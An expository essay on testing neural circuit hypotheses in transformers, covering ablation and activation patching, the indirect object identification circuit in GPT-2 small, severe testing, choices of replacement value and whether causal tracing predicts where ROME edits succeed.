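# Ablation and activation patching as tests of neural circuit hypotheses

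## Circuit hypotheses and what makes a test of them severe

A circuit hypothesis is the claim that a small part of a neural network carries out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Such hypotheses come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers automatically, without a programmer designing the parts, and researchers afterwards look for structure in the result. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, liken the field's methods to those of the life sciences, where researchers break a capacity into sub-functions, locate them, manipulate the parts and observe what happens.

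In ablation, a researcher replaces the output of part of a network to remove the information it carries. In activation patching, the researcher replaces it with the output that the same part produced on a different input. Either way, the researcher then checks whether the network still shows the behaviour. How far the result supports a circuit hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis claims and on how likely the same result would have been if the claim were false.

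### The transformer as a graph

The circuits discussed here sit inside transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. In between, it keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position and updates that vector layer by layer. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update in one line:

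*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *f*ₗ

Here *h*ₗ is the vector at one position after layer *l*, *a*ₗ is the output of that layer's attention heads, and *f*ₗ is the output of its MLP block. An attention head moves information between positions by assigning weights to the current and earlier tokens and bringing over a weighted mix of their contents. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block, transforms each position separately. Both add their output to a running total that researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to produce one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

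Because the stream is a sum, a head in layer nine can directly use what a head in layer two added, without any layer between them passing it along. It is therefore natural to represent the network as a graph. The nodes are components, usually heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one component to any later component that takes its output as input. A component's activation is the vector it outputs on a given input. A circuit is a subset of the components and edges, and the rest of the network is its complement. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat a head at each token position as a separate node.

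They worked on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Even without counting the MLP blocks and the edges, there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³. To run any one of these sets, the researcher must also decide what value replaces each input that a component has lost.

### Indirect object identification

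Wang and colleagues studied a task, now a standard example, that they call indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, so that the network could not rely on any particular name to find the answer. For this task they proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, which other researchers have since retested.

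The usual measure of performance is the logit difference, the score for the correct answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the network gives "Mary" a logit of 15.2 and "John" 11.7, a difference of 3.5. Under softmax, the logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so "Mary" is e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable as "John". If a researcher replaces the activation of one head and the logits become 13.4 and 12.4, the difference drops to 1.0. "Mary" is still more probable, but by a factor of less than three. Wang and colleagues measured a similar starting difference in GPT-2 small, an average of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

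The measure doesn't register changes that affect both names equally. If an ablation lowers both logits by two, the difference stays at 3.5, even if the network now gives "the" a higher probability than either name. This is convenient for studying how the network chooses between Mary and John, but it means that no experiment scored this way can catch a mistake about how the network predicts that a name should come next. That prediction is a sizeable part of the task, since the correct name gets only 49% of the probability on average, and much of the remainder presumably goes to words that are neither name.

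### Six claims in one sentence

"This circuit implements the behaviour" can mean at least six things. In a proposed IOI circuit, one head is labelled a "name mover" because it supposedly copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

1. A component influences the behaviour. Replace the name mover's activation and the logit difference changes.
2. The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. Ablate the complement and the logit difference stays near 3.5.
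3. Nothing outside the circuit contributes.
4. Every part of the circuit is needed.
5. Each part computes what its label says. The name mover does copy names.
6. The account holds on new prompts, including kinds of prompt that nobody used to find the circuit.

A circuit can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another. If a network runs two copies of the same mechanism, a circuit containing one copy reproduces the behaviour while the other copy still contributes from outside. The entire network, treated as a circuit, reproduces the behaviour exactly and leaves nothing outside, but it is worthless as a hypothesis because it singles out no part as the one that matters. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) therefore tests separately whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether it contains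 superfluous edges.

Even "contributes" and "needed" can apply differently to a single component and to a group. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP block after the first layer, but couldn't do it at all when they knocked out all of those blocks together. Somebody who tested the blocks only one at a time would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't need the group.

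The first four claims are location claims, about which components matter. The fifth is a role claim, about what a component computes. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies find a component with a causal effect and treat this as an explanation without specifying how the component operates. In their example, factual recall, researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, which suggested that facts could be edited by intervening there. Later work showed that the location of a fact did not reliably predict where an edit would succeed. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the researchers may have found the right location but misidentified its role.

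Wang and colleagues tested what their account predicts for new prompts. In their account, the network finds the names in the sentence, discards whichever occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. They therefore wrote passages in which both names occur twice, which leaves the rule no name to output. In one of them, John and Mary go to a shop, an extra sentence mentions that Mary enjoyed her day, and the last sentence breaks off just before naming the person to whom John gives some milk. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of these passages, against 0.7% normally, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors.

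This is decent evidence for the rule, because a network that simply avoided the subject of the last clause would still have answered correctly after a second "Mary". It is much weaker evidence for the circuit, because the experiment changes only the prompt and does not intervene on any head. The model also still predicted "Mary" about three times in four, which the rule alone does not explain. Some of the heads attended to the second "Mary" in these passages, which Wang and colleagues concede is beyond their analysis.

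Researchers have not agreed on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that branch of statistics, lists this as one of them.

### Severe tests

When does passing a test count as evidence? The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built an account of statistics around this question. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, lay down two conditions. A hypothesis *H* passes a severe test with some data if

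- (S-1) the data agree with *H*, and
- (S-2) the test would very probably have given a result in worse agreement with *H*, had *H* been false.

They illustrate this with a student who gets a very high mark on a hard exam. If students who have not mastered the material almost never score that high, her mark is good evidence that she has mastered it. On an exam where nearly everybody gets a high mark, hers would be just as consistent with mastery but very little evidence of it.

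The second condition matters most. In *Beyond Probabilism and Performance*, the opening chapter of *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) also gives a minimal, negative version of the requirement. Agreement with a claim is no evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement and had little or no ability to find flaws in the claim. She calls this "bad evidence, no test".

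Mayo gives an example from the nineteenth century. A Dr Playfair had found a formula linking the specific gravity of certain elements to their atomic weight. It seemed to fit many cases, though in half of them only after he had adjusted it. The philosopher C. S. Peirce then paired the specific gravities with the atomic weights of the wrong elements, and the formula fitted about as often. Mayo remarks that Playfair's law might still have been true, but his method had tested it poorly.

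Interpretability has its own versions of Peirce's exercise. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on its activations could still predict whether a sentence was positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy, although the random network had learned nothing about sentiment. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The paper also collects reports of several other methods, including circuit discovery, producing plausible explanations for random networks. A method can therefore return a plausible-looking circuit when there is no mechanism to find.

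Mayo and Spanos assign severity to the combination of a test, its outcome and a claim, not to a hypothesis on its own. Severity is also different from the probability that the hypothesis is true. The six claims therefore need separating. Suppose that ablating the name mover lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.0 over many prompts. If the head had no influence on the choice between the names, replacing its activation would have left the logit difference unchanged, so the claim of influence had a real chance of failing. The experiment is sound, but it barely tests the claim that the head *copies names*, because a head that suppressed "John", or one that only passed the position of "Mary" to later heads, could have produced the same fall.

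The definition's "very probably" needs careful interpretation for circuits, because a trained network of this kind is deterministic, and GPT-2 small computes the same logits whenever it is given the same prompt. The probability comes partly from the choice of prompts, which are a sample, and partly from the choice of components, but it depends mostly on what counts as the hypothesis being false. Mayo and Spanos develop their account for statistical models, where a hypothesis is false if some parameter departs from a stated value, and they only indicate how the account might extend to errors in general. A circuit hypothesis has no such orderly set of alternatives, so the researcher has to name some: that the head is an ordinary one, that it does a different job, or that the method would find as good a circuit in random weights. A test can be severe against one of these and useless against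 another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) raises a related objection, that researchers often rely on high scores on such tests instead of stating their causal assumptions.

### When almost any head would do

Suppose a researcher believes that a particular head plays a special role in IOI. She ablates it, the logit difference falls by 0.6, and she takes this as support for her hypothesis.

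Suppose she also ablates the other 143 heads, one at a time, and (again with invented numbers) 130 of them lower the logit difference by 0.6 or more. Then a head with no special role, picked at random from those 143, would have produced a fall that large with a probability of 130/143, or 91%. Her test had about a 9% chance of exposing the hypothesis if it was false. The result agrees with her hypothesis, so it satisfies (S-1), but the test fails (S-2) badly. If only three of the other heads do as much damage, the chance of exposure rises to 98%. Her original measurement is the same in both cases, so she cannot tell which case she is in without ablating the other heads. The choice of comparison group is also debatable. If ablating late heads does more harm in general, a late head should be compared with other late heads.

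GPT-2 small looks closer to the favourable case, at least for direct effects on the logits. Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct effect, leaving aside its influence through other heads, and found that only a few heads in the final layers had a large one, so a large direct effect does distinguish a head from most others.

How a researcher chose the head she is testing also matters. If she ablated all 144 heads and picked the one with the largest fall in logit difference, its rank is not a discovery about that head, because some head had to come first. Mayo compares this kind of selection to a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. With 10⁴³ sets of heads to choose from, there is a lot of room for such selection. It does not undermine every claim, though. The chosen head does influence the logit difference on those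 prompts, however she found it, and Mayo allows that the same data can sometimes both suggest a claim and test it stringently. But selection weakens the inference that a head has a special job because it stood out, and the expectation that it will stand out again on other prompts.

The same comparison works for whole circuits. Shi and colleagues took four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers, removed each one, and compared the damage with that from removing equally large random sets of edges from outside the circuit. Removing the circuit did significantly more damage in all four cases. But for IOI, and for a second task in GPT-2 small that involves comparing years, they also found that knocking out the entire network did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This makes damage a doubtful measure of how much a part matters, and they conclude that it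 is not enough to judge a circuit by. The anomaly appeared when they replaced activations with values from an altered prompt, but not when they used zeros.

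## How ablation and activation patching work

Besides the replacement value, on which Shi and colleagues' anomaly depended, a researcher has to choose the prompts, the part of the network to replace, the direction of the replacement and the measure of its effect. Each choice affects which claim the result can support.

### One experiment, step by step

An activation patching experiment needs a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is changed just enough to call for a different answer. For example, *PatchLens* (2026) pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the network completes with "Paris", with "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". To test whether the MLP block in layer 10 carries the information that distinguishes the two landmarks, a researcher runs the network three times.

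1. She runs the clean prompt and stores the block's activation.
2. She runs the corrupted prompt and records the logits.
3. She runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the block's activation with the stored one. Every later component then computes its output as usual from the altered input.

Her measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, follow Wang and colleagues in scaling the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

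normalised effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it restored the full clean result. If, for example, the difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the score is (0.5 + 3)/(4 + 3), or 0.5. Scores usually fall between 0 and 1, but a patch that pushes the network further towards "Rome" scores below 0. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing them all takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts, and several times as many if she patches each token position separately.

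The experiment can only detect what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this by pairing the Colosseum prompt with several others. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with its Italian translation locates components that deal with the language. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates components that determine which fact about the landmark the network retrieves. A component that only marks the sentence as about a location has much the same activation for the Louvre and the Colosseum, so patching it changes almost nothing, however much the network relies on it.

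The choice of corrupted prompt also affects results on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which reverses the right answer, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They missed most of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled name movers. When they instead corrupted the first two names, almost every version of the method found all three. They suspect that the first corruption traces which of two names is the answer, while the second traces the names themselves. A low score on one pair of prompts is therefore poor evidence that a component plays no part in the task.

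### Whole outputs, edges and paths

Replacing a component's whole output changes the input of every later component that uses it, which can hide how the components connect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of three components. In one, A influences C only through B. In the other, A influences C directly, and B also takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens the signal. Replacing A's whole output changes the result in both arrangements.

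To test whether A connects directly to C, the researcher replaces A's output only where it enters C. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines this as patching an edge. She computes the network as normal up to C, swaps one of C's inputs and continues from there. In a transformer, the residual stream is a sum, so she can subtract A's normal contribution from what C receives and add the replacement, while all other components still receive A's original output. If C's output changes, A has a direct connection to it. Replacing A's output on all of its outgoing edges at once is the same as replacing the whole output.

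A path is a complete chain from the network's input to its output, for instance from the word "Mary" through one early head and one late head to the logits. Isolating it takes more than patching the edges along it, because other chains may share those edges. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the usual solution, which is to unfold the network into a tree in which every chain has its own copy of each component. The number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. In GPT-2 small, a chain passes through at most one of twelve heads and at most one MLP block per layer. That leaves 13 × 2 = 26 options in each of twelve layers, or about 10¹⁷ chains, even before separating the token positions. By comparison, there are 156 heads and MLP blocks, and 11,611 edges if the input and output count as nodes. Miller and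 colleagues left paths out of their experiments for this reason. (The term "path patching" is not a reliable guide here, since Heimersheim and Nanda use it for a replacement that reaches a single target component, which is closer to an edge.)

### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

The Eiffel Tower experiment tests whether putting a clean activation into a corrupted run restores the behaviour. A researcher can also do the reverse, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising, and they emphasise that the two are not symmetric.

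In one example, components A and B feed a third component, C, and only C feeds the output. If C is an AND gate, it gives the right result only if both A and B are right. If C is an OR gate, one of them is enough.

| Patch | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A alone in a corrupted run | No effect, since B is still wrong | Behaviour returns |
| Restore C alone in a corrupted run | Behaviour returns | Behaviour returns |
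| Corrupt A alone in a clean run | Behaviour breaks | No effect, since B is still right |
| Corrupt C alone in a clean run | Behaviour breaks | Behaviour breaks |

B behaves exactly like A, so a researcher who restores components one at a time finds only C in the AND gate but all three in the OR gate. If she corrupts them one at a time, she finds all three in the AND gate but only C in the OR gate.

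Corrupting an activation tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. A is necessary but not sufficient in the AND gate, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR gate. "Necessary" here means that nothing else in the clean run makes up for the loss, and "sufficient" means sufficient given everything the corrupted run still shares with the clean one.

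An unchanged output is therefore easy to misread. In the AND gate, A carries half of the relevant information, but restoring it does not change the output. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere in the network, which is wrong in this case. Ablation results can be misread in the same way, since removing one component may have little effect even when it matters as part of a group, as with the MLP blocks that Wang and colleagues studied.

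Restoring a clean activation also brings back the results of all the clean computation before it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is random words, restoring the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", because its clean activation already depends on the head's output. Restoring only the head has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who only restored components would therefore report a circuit of one neuron. Corrupting components one at a time would also identify the head and both words.

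Running both sweeps works for the two gates above, but not in general. Suppose C is right if D is right and at least one of A and B is right. Restoring only A doesn't change C because D is still wrong, and corrupting only A doesn't change C because B is still right. She would therefore miss A in both sweeps, although it belongs to the mechanism. To find it, she would have to patch components in combination, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads alone.

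Miller and colleagues list four tests for a whole circuit. In a clean run, corrupting the circuit should destroy the behaviour, while corrupting its complement (everything outside the circuit) should leave the behaviour intact. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring the behaviour back, while restoring the complement should not. Corrupting the complement and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit alone is enough, but corrupting the complement is the stricter test. When the researcher restores the circuit in a corrupted run, its clean outputs also flow into components outside it, and those components may help produce the right answer. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit prevents this, so a circuit with an important part missing is more likely to pass the restoration test.

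### What to put in a component's place

To ablate a component, a researcher has to choose a vector to represent its absence, because the network has no setting for "no output".

| Replacement | What goes in | What it removes | What it keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | Everything, including what is the same on every prompt | Later layers may never have received zeros in training |
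| Mean ablation | The component's average over a set of prompts | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever the prompts in the set share |
| Resample ablation | Its activation on another prompt | What is specific to the current prompt | What the prompts share, plus details of the other prompt |
| Gaussian noise | The normal value plus random noise | More or less, depending on the noise level | The remainder |
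| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage on average | What is specific to the current prompt | Whatever a single fitted constant can convey |

The information that mean ablation preserves depends on the prompts used to compute the average. An average over IOI sentences still contains what all of them share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it lets researchers isolate one task while leaving general grammar in place. Mean ablation can also preserve information by accident. Li and Janson noticed that, because the IOI sentences vary in length, the average at the last position of the longest sentence would be that sentence's own activation. They avoided this by pooling the later positions.

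The information that resample ablation removes depends on how the researcher picks the other prompt. Li and Janson draw it at random from the task. If the researcher instead uses a corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one only in the names, the replacement removes only what differs between the two prompts, and resample ablation is the same as patching in the corrupting direction.

Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent key words at the network's input, called embeddings, and then restore clean activations one by one. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 as causal tracing. It needs no second prompt, but the noise doesn't reliably remove the information. Li and Janson found that adding noise to the subject of a factual prompt lowered GPT-2 XL's average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while replacing the subject with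 a fixed vector lowered it to 8.7%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still recover the right answer with only slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information that the network needs, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a classifier has two possible prompts, and its later layers rely on a single component to identify which one it received. If that information is deleted, the best the classifier can do is give each answer a probability of one half. Its loss, the penalty for a bad prediction, is log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other prompt, the classifier gives the wrong answer with complete confidence and the loss is infinite. The component carries the same information in both cases, so the extra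 damage comes entirely from the false signal.

Optimal ablation tries to keep the false signal as small as possible. Writing M(*x*) for the network's output on prompt *x* and M(*x*, *a*) for its output when the component has the value *a*, the method chooses

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(M(*x*, *a*), M(*x*)) over the prompts

where *L* measures how far the ablated output lies from the original. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average. The proof takes one step. A value drawn at random does, on average, the average of the damage done by the individual values, and an average cannot be smaller than its smallest member. Zeros, means and randomly resampled activations are all replacements of this kind.

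Li and Janson compared the methods on IOI for the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. They measured damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the ablated and original predictions are identical. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage measured by the older methods. The methods also ranked the components differently. The rank correlation with the reference method, replacement with matched prompts, was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

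A replacement value tuned to preserve the output may do so by activating a mechanism that the network did not previously use for the task. Li and Janson concede this, but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because a network that kept many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. Their argument is less convincing because researchers had already found backup heads in IOI that take over when the usual ones fail. In any case, optimal ablation makes it harder to show that a component is important and easier to show that a circuit is sufficient.

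### Two components and three verdicts

An invented example shows how much the result can depend on the replacement value. Suppose the later layers of a network function only if a component's output has a magnitude of at least 3. Component P always outputs 5. Component Q outputs +5 on half of the prompts and −5 on the other half, and the sign is unrelated to the answer.

Under zero ablation, both outputs become 0 and the later layers fail, so the researcher concludes that P and Q are both essential. Under mean ablation, P's output stays at its average of 5, but Q's becomes 0, halfway between two values that both work, so only Q looks essential. Under resample ablation, P still outputs 5 and Q outputs either +5 or −5. Both values are large enough for the later layers to work, so neither component looks essential.

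All of these measurements are correct. The network does depend on P and Q, since it breaks down without a large enough output from them, but neither carries information about the answer. Zero and mean ablation would both have seemed to confirm the false hypothesis that Q carries such information, and only resampling would have shown that it is false. Advocates of resampling use this as part of their argument for it. But resampling cannot test the hypothesis that the network needs the constant 5 from P, because it puts the same 5 back every time.

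Optimal ablation would give the same answer as resampling here, since any constant of size 3 or more does no harm. Adding noise could give either answer, depending on the amount. If the researcher adds noise directly to P's output, the output's size falls below 3 about 2% of the time when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and about 29% of the time when it has a standard deviation of 5.

### Activations outside their normal range

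Zero ablation misleads in this example because it gives the later layers a value they never received in training. A network's response to such off-distribution values may reveal little about how it works on ordinary text.

The problem can occur even when each component stays within its usual range. Suppose a third component R always has the same sign as Q, and the later layers fail if the signs differ. Resampling Q then breaks the network on about half of the prompts, even though +5 and −5 are both normal values for Q, because it gives Q and R opposite signs. Li and Janson argue that this is the usual situation inside a network, because a neuron's value is almost fully determined by the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any intervention creates a combination that never occurs naturally. They think it is more useful to ask whether the difference matters to later computation. An unusual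 value does no harm if later layers respond to it as they would to the original, but a normal value from a different prompt can still distort their output.

In 2023, when nearly every study corrupted prompts and measured effects differently, Zhang and Nanda found some evidence that Gaussian noise can distort patching results. They compared it with token replacement, which swaps the key word for a similar one, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". The IOI name movers normally place 58% of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement kept this pattern but exchanged the roles of the two names. With noise, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that, in Wang and colleagues' account, largely control the name movers. This recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (a normalised score of 1.04),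 but only about half after noise (0.49).

Noise also reversed the apparent role of one first-layer head. Wang and colleagues had evidence that the head helps with the task by signalling that a name occurs twice, but it appeared to hurt performance in the noise experiments. Its usual attention pattern largely disappeared, which suggests that the noise disrupted the head's normal operation. Zhang and Nanda call all this tentative evidence.

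The choice of corruption also changed Zhang and Nanda's results for factual recall. Meng and colleagues had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-to-middle MLP layers. Using noise on 145 pairs of factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16. It was two to five times as high as with token replacement, where it hardly stood out. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the noise results are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks token replacement gave the sharper peak. Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimal constant in the same model and got sharper results for the attention layers at the last word. The largest effect rose from 20.2% to 42.6%, while the average effect in a group of middle layers dropped from 7.0% to 1.7%. The peaks in such plots therefore depend on both the model and the corruption method.

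Restoring several neighbouring layers at once also contributed to Meng and colleagues' peak. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects, and found that joint restoration typically gave a peak at least 20% higher. An AND gate spread across layers would produce this pattern, but it means that the peak is an effect of the group of layers rather than of the middle layer alone.

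### How the measure can mislead

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, mainly because a probability cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two heads that work against the right answer in IOI. In the corrupted runs, the average probability of the right name was only 3%, so restoring one of these heads could lower it by at most three percentage points. One head lowered it by 2.2 points, which was below the detection threshold of about 2.7. Both heads were detected using the logit difference.

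Probabilities also exaggerate some effects. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference too, but warn that it can improve when a patch merely breaks the computation. In a corrupted run the network strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that leaves both answers equally likely improves the score. With the invented numbers from the Eiffel Tower experiment, such a patch would move the difference from −3 to 0, giving a normalised effect of 3/7, or 43%. A researcher who looked only at that number might report that the component carries nearly half of the relevant information, even though the patch only broke the model. Checking the two logits separately guards against this, because a patch that restores the right answer should raise the logit for "Paris",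 not only lower the one for "Rome".

A result should be stated with all of these choices. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in terms of causal inference. An intervention shows how a particular edit changes a particular measure over a set of prompts. According to the paper, if ablating a circuit changes the behaviour, this establishes an effect for the chosen ablation on those prompts, but does not yet establish that the behaviour has a unique location. In the P and Q example, Q is essential under mean ablation, but the claim "Q is essential" has no definite meaning unless it specifies what replaces Q.

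### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues designed ROME, a method that rewrites a single fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. They were guided by the idea that a fact is best edited where the network stores it, and they chose the layer using averaged causal tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this reasoning holds for individual facts.

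They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers. This effect is the share of the lost probability that returns when they restore clean activations in a noised run. They then used ROME at each of those layers to insert a falsehood, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by the increase in the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

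Edits did not work better at layers with larger tracing effects, although they should have if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

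ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so success barely varied within most layers, which may have left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues partly address this. They got the same result with other measures of success, including whether an edit carries over to paraphrases and whether it leaves similar facts unchanged. They also repeated the experiment with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. The relationship was closest in an artificial task that copied the set-up of causal tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noised prompt, but tracing still added only about 3%.

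Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing identifies which activations carry a fact while the network processes a prompt, which is a different question from where to edit that fact. They don't conclude that the method is wrong. The network builds up the information over many layers, and an edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. They admit that this explanation is surprising, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Their experiments cover short factual prompts and models of up to six billion parameters, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge could behave differently.

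The finding undermines a common way of confirming a location claim. Many researchers have edited the component that their analysis picked out and counted the expected change in behaviour as support for the analysis. For facts in GPT-J, an edit at almost any layer would have succeeded, so a successful edit does not show that the researcher picked the right layer.

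## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit hypothesis covers many parts of a network, but a single edit or patched head tests only one of them. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria for testing their IOI circuit as a whole. Later researchers still use these criteria, sometimes with altered definitions.

### The IOI circuit

"Interpretability in the Wild" found the indirect object identification circuit by working backwards from the logits. The paper replaced each head's output with its value on a matching prompt with three unrelated names. Every other head was held at its normal value, so the replacement could reach the logits only directly or through MLP blocks. The heads with the largest effects became the last stage of the circuit. The paper then took the inputs of those heads as the new target, looked for the heads that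 influenced them, and continued back to the early layers.

For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", their account runs forwards as follows.

1. Two *previous token heads* copy information about each word to the next position, so the position of "went" also carries information about "John".
2. At the second "John", three *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John", and four *induction heads* attend to "went", which they locate through the information stored there. Both groups signal that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.
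3. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) bring this signal to the last position and steer the next heads away from "John".
4. Three *name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Two *negative name movers* instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Eight *backup name movers* take over if the name movers are missing. The circuit has 26 heads in total.

The evidence for these roles is uneven. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of names through each head's weights and checked which logits rose. The name ranked in the top five over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they varied the repeated name and its position separately, and found that the position signal had over twice the effect of the name. They omitted some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads because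 they lacked time.

### Three formulas

*F*(*C*) is the average logit difference over IOI prompts when a circuit *C* runs with its complement ablated. *M* is the full network, and *C* \ *K* is the circuit without a set of components *K*.

- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| should be small for every *K* inside *C*.
- **Minimality:** for every component *v* in *C*, there should be some *K* in the rest of *C* for which |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large.

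Lower scores are better for the first two and higher scores for the third.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. They averaged activations over prompts with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI prompts would still have encoded that one name occurs twice. They averaged within each sentence template so that a verb's activation was not mixed with a noun's. They never ablated the MLP blocks, so the circuit they scored included all twelve MLP blocks of GPT-2 small as well as the 26 heads.

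### Faithfulness and errors that cancel

The gap between network and circuit was 0.46, or 13% of the network's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87%. A table in the paper's appendix lists a logit difference of 2.62 for the circuit with nothing removed, which implies a recovery of 74%. Other ablation methods give different scores again. The backward tracing did not guarantee a result like this, so the circuit could have failed this test.

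Testing faithfulness reveals when a circuit lacks an indispensable part. When Wang and colleagues removed the four S-inhibition heads from the circuit, the logit difference fell to 0.24, indicating that the name movers need those heads to find the right name.

A faithfulness test can miss omissions that offset each other. Removing the two negative name movers from the circuit raised the logit difference to 4.07, above the full network's 3.56. A circuit that omits them can therefore also omit some helpful heads and still have a logit difference close to the full network's.

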